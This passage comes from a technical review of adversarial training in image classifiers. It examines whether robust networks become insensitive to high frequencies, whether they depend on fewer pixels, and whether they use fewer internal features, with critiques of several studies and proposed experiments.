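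To check whether the frequencies came from the data or from the network's design, they reversed the order of the frequencies in every image. A standard DenseNet-121 (a 121-layer convolutional network) still reached 91.2% accuracy on the flipped CIFAR-10 images, compared with 93.0% on the originals. The pattern of margins reversed on MNIST and ImageNet, although not perfectly. With adversarial training, it reversed on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The invariant directions therefore largely follow the data. The design still matters, since the DenseNet's accuracy under attack was 54.9% on the original images and 42.3% on the flipped ones.

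Removing high frequencies from the training images can make a network invariant to them without adversarial training. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues filtered the CIFAR-10 training images this way, standard training produced a network with large high-frequency margins. Its accuracy on the original test images was about three percentage points lower than that of a normal network, trained on unfiltered images. The normal network classified only 27.5% of the filtered images correctly, so it had depended heavily on the frequencies that the filter removed.

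The study also measured margins in standard networks using a random set of perpendicular directions in place of frequencies. The margins were then about the same in every block of directions, because each random block contains a little of every frequency. Similar margins across one set of directions are therefore weak evidence that a network has no preferred directions. The study did not measure margins for individual pixels.

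More recent work finds a similar shift towards low frequencies. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) reports that adversarial examples fool standard convolutional networks and transformers mainly through middle and high frequencies, and robust ones mainly through low and middle frequencies. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) found that, under l∞ attacks on ImageNet, the standard transformer relied more on middle frequencies than the robust one did.

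However, relying on low frequencies doesn't seem to be enough to make a network robust. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) reports that using image filtering to bias networks towards low frequencies did not make them more robust. The filtering shifted the networks' reliance on different frequencies more than guidance from neural data did, even though that guidance improved robustness.

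Frequencies may also only roughly match the directions that matter. *Robustifying ℓ∞ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models* (2021) suggests that the vulnerable directions of robust networks line up with the main directions of variation among the training images. It bases this on the observation that attacks on robust networks tend to look like parts of real images, which is suggestive but doesn't measure alignment.

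### Why ignoring high frequencies is different from ignoring pixels

In a two-pixel image, the low-frequency component is the sum of the pixels and the high-frequency component is their difference, each divided by √2. A classifier that ignores the high-frequency component depends equally on both pixels, and one that ignores the second pixel depends equally on both components.

The conflict is similar in larger images. The filtered CIFAR-10 images kept a quarter of the frequencies in each colour channel (16 × 16 of 32 × 32). If a gradient were non-zero at only one pixel, on average three quarters of its squared length would lie in the removed frequencies, so a network that ignored those frequencies could not have such a gradient.

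A robust network could have gradients that are both smooth and sparse if it responded to an object and ignored the background. For example, a gradient that is constant on an 8 × 8 patch of a 32 × 32 image and zero elsewhere is sparse, with a Gini index of 0.94. It also consists mostly of low frequencies, because neighbouring pixels nearly always have the same value.

The attack norm also matters when comparing these results. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used l2 training, and Lunk and colleagues found that l2 training did not make gradients sparser in their CIFAR-10 experiments. Together, the two studies suggest that a network can lose much of its sensitivity to high frequencies without depending on fewer pixels.

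### Fifty perpendicular directions around an image

Researchers choose frequency directions in advance, whereas Paiton and colleagues derived directions from the network itself. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they searched for the smallest l2 change that reached the decision boundary, then for the smallest such change perpendicular to the first, and so on until they had 50 mutually perpendicular directions. They did this for a standard ResNet-50 and for one adversarially trained with a perturbation budget of 0.5.

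The decision boundary was much farther from the images in the robust network than in the standard one. Moving the images by 0.5 along their tenth-closest directions reduced the standard network's accuracy to 0%, while the robust network kept 87.2%. In both networks, the distance to the boundary grew slowly from one direction to the next, with the largest increases over the first few. Moving the images along random directions in the space these directions span also reached the boundary at fairly similar distances, especially in the robust network.

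Adversarial training flattened the boundaries, but the search still found 50 directions for every image, which is evidence that the boundaries remain curved. If a classifier has only two classes and a flat boundary, the shortest path to it is along the normal, and moving perpendicular to the normal never reaches the boundary. With ten classes and flat boundaries, the search could find at most nine directions, ignoring complications from the limits on pixel values.

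Pixels that hardly matter along the closest direction may therefore matter along the next one. Describing the boundary by a single preferred direction towards the nearest wrong class also seems incomplete, because adversarial training increased the variety of wrong classes around images in eight of the ten categories, and in six of them for a larger network, a WideResNet-70.

Paiton and colleagues did not measure the angles between the directions they found and the pixel axes, so their results neither support nor contradict pixel alignment. Those directions would make alignment fairly easy to measure. Unless limits on pixel values interfere, the shortest change that moves an image to the decision boundary is parallel to the boundary's normal at the point it reaches, so the change and the normal have the same Hoyer sparsity.

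One could also project each pixel axis onto the space spanned by all 50 directions. The squared length of the projection would average 50/3,072, or about 0.016, across pixels for any network. Finding many pixels with squared lengths near zero in the robust network but not in the standard one would be good evidence that the robust network is insensitive to those pixels along all 50 directions. An l∞-trained network would be best for this test, because the budget of 0.5 is plausible only as an l2 limit when pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the two-pixel argument predicts no extra concentration under l2 training.

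### Whether the preferred axes follow the attack

The mathematics of l∞ training also applies to coordinates other than pixels. If a matrix Q rotates an image into new coordinates and the attacker can change each coordinate by up to ε, the attack can reduce the margin of a linear classifier with weights w by up to ε‖Qw‖₁. Training should therefore favour weights that are sparse in the new coordinates.

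Suppose two pixels have class means of ±(0.8, 0.6) and independent noise of variance 1, and the attack has ε = 0.2. Soft-thresholding in the attack's own coordinates gives the best weights, up to an overall scale:

| Attack | Weights on the pixels | Weights on their sum and difference |
|---|---|---|
| l2 | 0.80, 0.60 | 0.99, 0.14 |
| l∞ on pixels | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.71, 0.14 |
| l∞ on the sum and difference | 0.56, 0.56 | 0.79, 0 |

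The data are the same in every row, so rotating the attacker's square is enough to make the boundary diagonal in pixel space and perfectly aligned with the sum.

Awasthi and colleagues trained deep networks against l∞ attacks on either pixels or frequencies, and each network was most robust to attacks in the coordinates used in its training. The transform between pixels and frequencies preserves l2 length, and both attacks had a budget of 0.06, so the two sets of allowed perturbations were boxes of the same size and shape that differed only in orientation. As a check, they also trained networks on l1, l2 and l∞ attacks in both sets of coordinates. On CIFAR-10, each of these networks' accuracy under l2 attacks on pixels was within 0.15 percentage points of its accuracy under l2 attacks on frequencies.

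These results are consistent with decision boundaries aligning with the axes the attack uses, but accuracy measures alignment only indirectly. A network could resist attacks on frequencies by shrinking the parts of its gradient those attacks exploit most, without making the gradient sparse.

The best network trained on all six attacks kept 39.1% accuracy under l∞ attacks on pixels and 42.3% under l∞ attacks on frequencies, compared with 44.0% and 51.9% for networks trained only on the attack being tested. A gradient can't be concentrated on a few pixels and a few frequencies at once, so a network apparently doesn't need a gradient that is extremely concentrated in either to get most of the robustness of single-attack training.

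Testing with frequencies has another disadvantage, because convolutional networks may favour them even without training on attacks. Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021) studied linear convolutional networks, which compute a linear score through layers of convolutions, in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*. Ordinary gradient descent on a two-layer version tends towards weights whose frequency coefficients have a small l1 norm. They showed that this makes the classifier robust to l∞ attacks on frequencies, even without adversarial training. If a convolutional network trained on frequency attacks had gradients with few frequencies, the cause could be the attack, the architecture or the images.

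### The missing rotation test

A direct test would rotate the attacker's box, retrain the network, and measure the sparsity of the boundary normal in both pixel coordinates and the rotated ones. None of these studies does this. Lunk and colleagues come close by comparing l∞ and l2 training, since an l2 ball has no preferred axes. But the ball and the box also differ in shape and in how far they let an image move, whereas rotating the box changes only its orientation.

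Awasthi and colleagues' method would work for any rotation. They placed two fixed layers in front of the network, one to transform the image and one to transform it back, and attacked the values between them. The network receives ordinary images, so its convolutions still work on neighbouring pixels. Rotating the images themselves would scatter each object across the whole input and make the task much harder.

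The two explanations predict different results:

| Training attack | If the axes follow the attack | If the axes follow only the data and architecture |
|---|---|---|
| l∞ on pixels | Normals become sparser in pixels | Same change in both sets of coordinates as with the other attacks |
| l∞ on rotated coordinates | Normals become sparser in rotated coordinates, with little change in pixels | Same change as with the other attacks |
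| l2 | Little change in either | Same change as with the other attacks |

Lunk and colleagues found sparser pixel gradients under l∞ training but not under l2 training, which is already evidence against the right-hand column. Training with the rotated box would show whether the axes of the l∞ box cause the sparsity.

A random rotation makes the entries of any fixed vector look like random draws from a Gaussian distribution, so a standard network's boundary normal should have a Hoyer sparsity of about 0.21 in the rotated coordinates. If training on the rotated attack raised the sparsity clearly above 0.21, that would be strong evidence that the attack determines which axes the normal aligns with.

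A failure to rise would be harder to interpret. In random coordinates, the spreading effect that *The Fourth Quadrant* describes would make the l1 norm of a CIFAR-10 normal about 44 times its l2 norm, almost regardless of the normal's direction in pixel space. To lower that ratio, the network would have to find useful features that are sparse in random coordinates, and photographs may contain none. A gentler rotation, such as replacing each pair of neighbouring pixels with their sum and difference, would help because some useful features should remain sparse in those coordinates.

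The budgets would also need adjusting to give the networks similar clean accuracy, since a less accurate network may have sparser gradients simply because it uses less of the image. Even then, the pixel axes would have some influence, because clipping the attacked images to the valid pixel range of 0 to 1 cuts the rotated box along the original axes. Using CIFAR-10 images with few very dark or very bright pixels would reduce this effect.

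## Do adversarially trained networks use fewer internal features?

Pixel alignment does not determine how many internal features a network uses. A network that classifies images by their average brightness depends on every pixel but has only one internal feature. A network that depends on a single pixel could have nine internal features, each a hidden unit that switches on at a different brightness level (0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9). If adversarial training on MNIST replaced the first network with the second, the decision would depend on 783 fewer pixels but use eight more internal features.

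A network that reads only a few pixels can still have many independent internal features, because its hidden units are nonlinear. If every internal feature were a weighted sum of pixels, a network that reads k pixels could have at most k independent ones. In the robust MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, by contrast, only three first-layer filters are active, but they cover the whole image.

### Superposition and dropped features

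Internal features are hard to count because they don't have to correspond to individual units. A layer with n units can represent more than n features by giving each its own direction in the space of the units' activations, which is called superposition. The directions can't all be perpendicular, so activating one feature slightly activates others. This interference does little harm when few features are active at once, because negative biases can cancel small activations.

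An attacker can combine small amounts of interference from many features. Suppose one feature's direction has a dot product of 0.1 with the directions of 50 others. Raising each of the 50 by 0.05 raises the first feature by 50 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.25, while changing the first feature directly by 0.05 would raise it by only 0.05. Representing fewer features can reduce this interference, so adversarial training may favor networks that do so.

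Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this with small models that compress 100 input values, most of them zero at any time, into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct the inputs. Half of the training loss in the robust models came from single-step l2 attacks with a budget of 10% of the input's length. The robust models represented fewer features per hidden unit than standard models trained on equally sparse inputs. In one pair of models, the average interference was about twice as high in the standard model as in the robust one.

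Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, used the same kind of model to find out which features disappear. The data had 30 strong features, multiplied by 6, and 70 weak or "non-robust" ones, multiplied by 0.2. Elimadi counted a feature as dropped if its weight vector was shorter than 0.01, and trained models at four sparsity levels, with 78% to 90% of the inputs set to zero. At every level, the adversarially trained model dropped exactly the 70 weak features. The standard model dropped none at the two highest sparsity levels. The 30 remaining features still outnumbered the 20 hidden units, so adversarial training reduced superposition without eliminating it.

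The clear result depends a lot on the experiment's design. The attack budget was 10% of the average input length, and the strong features make up nearly all of that length. At 90% sparsity, the budget was about 0.95 and an active weak feature had a value of about 0.19, so the attacker could erase about 25 weak features at once. The weak features in the dataset of Tsipras and colleagues lost their weights for a similar reason. Elimadi also left out the sparsity levels where the type of training made little difference. Both models dropped most features at 70% sparsity and below, and kept all of them at 98% and above.

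The experiment can't separate internal features from input features, because each feature in the model is also one input value. When the model drops an internal feature, it also stops using that input. The attack was l2, so the l1 penalty that the two-pixel argument relies on can't explain the result.

Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so Gorton and Lewis used an indirect measure for ImageNet classifiers. They took ResNet-18s trained with l2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5, and trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of each network's four main stages. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs an activation vector as a sum of a few directions (here 8, 16 or 32) from a much larger learned dictionary. With the same number of active directions, the reconstruction error was lower for the more robust networks. Gorton and Lewis infer that these networks have less superposition, because a dictionary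 can more easily cover a layer with fewer features.

Gorton and Lewis could think of no other explanation, but a few dictionary entries can also rebuild a layer well if most of its variance lies along a few directions, even if the layer represents many weak features too. They standardised the activations, which equalises their overall scale but doesn't rule this out. The paper also lists layer widths four times those of an ordinary ResNet-18, so the exact architecture is unclear.

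A network can also become more robust without representing fewer features. In *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained a network to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by a fixed number. The network represented the numbers using sines and cosines in perpendicular directions, with no superposition, but small perturbations caused errors. Certified training, which minimises a bound on the worst-case loss, raised the network's accuracy under attacks of size 0.005 from 0% to 85%. Larger attacks still succeeded by disrupting the same sines and cosines.

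In a simpler classification task, Stevinson and colleagues found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts when the hidden layer had a separate dimension for every class. Superposition can therefore cause vulnerability, but greater robustness alone is not evidence that a network has fewer features.

### Dimensions of the last hidden layer

Ramesh, Roy and colleagues (2025) seem to have reached the opposite conclusion in *The Easy Path to Robustness*. They trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and applied principal component analysis to the 512-unit last hidden layer. This method finds perpendicular directions in order of how much the activations vary along them. Accounting for 95% of the variance took 12 directions in a standard network and 143 in an adversarially trained one. They interpret the difference as a sign that robust networks use more of their capacity.

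The number of components is a poor guide to the number of features, because it depends heavily on how far apart the classes are. Suppose a layer has a variance of 10 along each of nine directions that separate the classes, and 0.01 along each of 500 others. Reaching 95% of the total variance then takes 34 components. If the variance along each of the nine class directions falls to 5, it takes 259 components, although the layer has gained no new directions.

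The figure of 12 probably results from neural collapse, which occurs late in standard training. The activations for all training images of a class gather around a single point, and the points for different classes spread out evenly. Ten such points span only nine dimensions, so a collapsed ten-class network needs about nine components, however many features its earlier layers use.

Ramesh and colleagues trained the robust network in this comparison with TRADES rather than ordinary PGD adversarial training. TRADES is a variant that trains on clean images and adds a penalty for any change in the predictions under attack. *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods on CIFAR-10. After 400 epochs (passes through the training data), PGD training had produced neural collapse on both clean and attacked training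 images. TRADES had not, and its measures of deviation from collapse were roughly ten times as large.

A ResNet-18 trained with PGD for long enough might therefore need far fewer than 143 components on its training images. It could still need many on test images, where Su and colleagues found no collapse after standard training and results even further from collapse after adversarial training.

*Supervised Learning Has a Geometric Blind Spot* (Rajput, 2026) compares standard training with PGD training in a small vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10. The estimated intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of coordinates needed to describe the activations, was 42.3 after standard training and 44.1 after PGD training. That is an increase of only 4%, compared with a factor of 12 for TRADES, though the numbers aren't directly comparable because Ramesh and colleagues used a different architecture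 and measure.

### Features shared between classes

Cars and trucks both have wheels, so a classifier could use one wheel feature for both classes. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, measured this kind of sharing:

1. For each test image, multiply the activation of every unit in the last hidden layer by its weight in the score of the correct class.
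2. Average the resulting vectors over all images of a class.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between the average vectors of every pair of classes.
4. Add up the positive similarities.

CIFAR-10 has 90 ordered pairs of classes, so the highest possible score is 90. The scores for PGD training varied a lot with the stage of training:

| l∞ budget | Epoch 10 | Most robust epoch | Last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
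| 8/255 | 16.7 | 25.6 | 9.0 |
| 12/255 | 15.6 | 18.9 | 8.7 |
| 16/255 | 14.4 | 17.5 | 8.4 |

Wei and colleagues report that standard networks scored well below robust ones, which they say typically score more than 20. At the usual budget of 8/255, the score was that high at the most robust epoch but had fallen to 9.0 by the last epoch. Accuracy under attack fell from 47.8% to 42.5% over the same period. The comparison with standard training is also uneven, because they used attacked images for the robust networks and clean images for the standard ones. An attack pushes an image's activations towards other classes, which could make the classes look more alike.

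More sharing between classes doesn't mean more features overall. If two classes use ten features each, the network has 20 features when they share none and 15 when they share five. A network with a fixed number of features could also increase its sharing score by using them for more classes.

The theory in the same paper also suggests that adversarial training with a large budget leaves fewer features in use. Wei and colleagues analysed a linear classifier with three classes, in which each class has its own feature and each pair of classes shares one. Above a certain budget, adversarial training sets the weights on the shared features to zero and keeps those on the class-specific features positive. They also proved that keeping the shared features would make correct classification under attack more likely. Robust networks might therefore lose useful features during training, which fits the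 falling scores in the table.

### Directions of greatest sensitivity

A network can also represent many features but be sensitive to changes in only a few of them. The Jacobian describes this sensitivity. It contains the derivative of each entry in the network's internal representation with respect to each pixel. Its singular values give the strength of the response along a set of perpendicular directions in pixel space, and the number of large ones limits how many independent features a small change to the image can noticeably affect. Its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, measures total sensitivity.

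Rajput argues that PGD training lowers this total sensitivity but concentrates what remains in some directions. In the vision transformer, PGD training with an l∞ budget of 4/255 reduced the Frobenius norm from 34.58 to 2.99. The class-layout score, which is the average distance between images of the same class divided by the average distance between class centres, rose from 1.093 to 1.353. The classes therefore became less distinct even though the representation responded less to changes in the image. Rajput's explanation is that each attack moves an image in one direction, so training suppresses the response along that direction and the remaining sensitivity can concentrate in others.

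Neither number measures how concentrated the sensitivity is. The Frobenius norm combines all directions into one total. It also depends on scale. A network could shrink its representation tenfold and enlarge its final weights to compensate, which would cut the norm tenfold without changing any decision. The layout score describes how the images are arranged, and it can rise for many reasons unrelated to concentrated sensitivity.

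The mathematical argument also appears to contain an error. The argument uses the ratio of the total squared sensitivity to the squared sensitivity along the attack direction, which equals 1 when all the sensitivity lies along that direction. Rajput writes that PGD training pushes this ratio towards 1. But suppose a network has a sensitivity of 10 along the attack direction and 3 along another. If training reduces the first to 1, the ratio rises from (100 + 9)/100 = 1.09 to (1 + 9)/1 = 10, which is further from 1.

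An earlier result gives a reason to expect sensitivity to become more even. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) proves that one form of adversarial training, which penalises changes in the class scores, is equivalent to penalising the operator norm of the Jacobian of those scores. This norm is the largest change in the scores that an input change of fixed size can cause. When both changes are measured in the l2 norm, it is the Jacobian's largest singular value.

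Suppose the singular values are 10, 3 and 1, and training cuts the largest to 3. The Frobenius norm falls from 10.5 to 4.4, and the first direction's share of the squared norm falls from 91% to 47%. Total sensitivity can therefore drop sharply while spreading more evenly across directions. Roth and colleagues found in experiments that adversarial training dampened the singular values. Whether the remaining sensitivity is more or less concentrated depends on how much each value falls.

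Rajput partially measured this, but only on the standard network. Rajput set aside the five strongest directions in the loss gradients and found that the next 50 accounted for 26.3% of the representation's response to random noise. If all 3,072 directions mattered equally, 50 of them would account for 1.6%. The standard network's response was thus already quite concentrated, and repeating the measurement on the PGD-trained network would test the claim much better. Even a highly concentrated Jacobian would not imply that the network relies on only a few pixels, since each direction can mix all of them.

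### Whether the findings conflict

The studies measure different things, and most of them use different kinds of training as well:

| Study | What it measures | Adversarial training | Result compared with standard training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elimadi | Features with non-negligible weights | One-step l2, small models | Fewer |
| Gorton and Lewis | Autoencoder error, as a sign of superposition | l2, ImageNet | Lower |
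| Ramesh and colleagues | Directions that hold 95% of the variance | TRADES, CIFAR-10 | More (143 and 12) |
| Wei and colleagues | Overlap between the features of different classes | PGD, CIFAR-10 | Higher at the most robust epoch |
| Rajput | Total sensitivity of the representation | PGD, CIFAR-10 | Lower (2.99 and 34.58) |

All five results could hold for the same pair of networks. Suppose a standard network has 100 independent features in perpendicular directions. Nine have a variance of 10 and the other 91 have a variance of 0.05, so nine components are enough to reach 95% of the total variance. Adversarial training then leaves 30 features, each with a variance of 1, and reaching 95% takes 29 components. The network now has 70 fewer features but needs 20 more components. Overlap between classes could rise because ten classes share 30 features instead of 100, and total sensitivity could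 fall because the network no longer responds to the other 70.

This example shows only that the results are compatible, and real networks may behave differently. The evidence for fewer features is the more relevant of the two, because dimensions and overlap between classes aren't counts of features. But it is weak, because it comes from small models with a built-in answer and from an indirect measure in ImageNet networks. Allen-Zhu and Li's feature purification theory suggests a third possibility, that adversarial training cleans up a network's existing features and leaves their number about the same.

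Researchers would need to count the features that each network's decisions depend on. They could train the same architecture on the same dataset separately with standard training, PGD and TRADES, and compare networks with similar clean accuracy at several stages of training. For each network, they would fit sparse autoencoders to the same layers and check that the network stays accurate when the reconstructed activations replace the originals. They would then remove dictionary features, starting with the least important, and record how many must remain for the network to retain 95% of its original accuracy on clean test images.

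Removing features tests whether the network uses them, since a network can represent a feature without using it in any decision. The count can also depend on the size of the dictionary, because a larger one may split a single feature into several. A lower count for the PGD-trained network would be convincing only if it appeared across a wide range of dictionary sizes.

Researchers could also count the pixels each of these networks needs in a similar way, under both l∞ and l2 training, to test whether the number of pixels falls along with the number of internal features. According to the two-pixel argument, the number of pixels should fall only under l∞ training, whereas the evidence for reduced superposition comes from l2 training. If the number of internal features fell under both norms but the number of pixels fell only under l∞, the two effects would probably have different causes.
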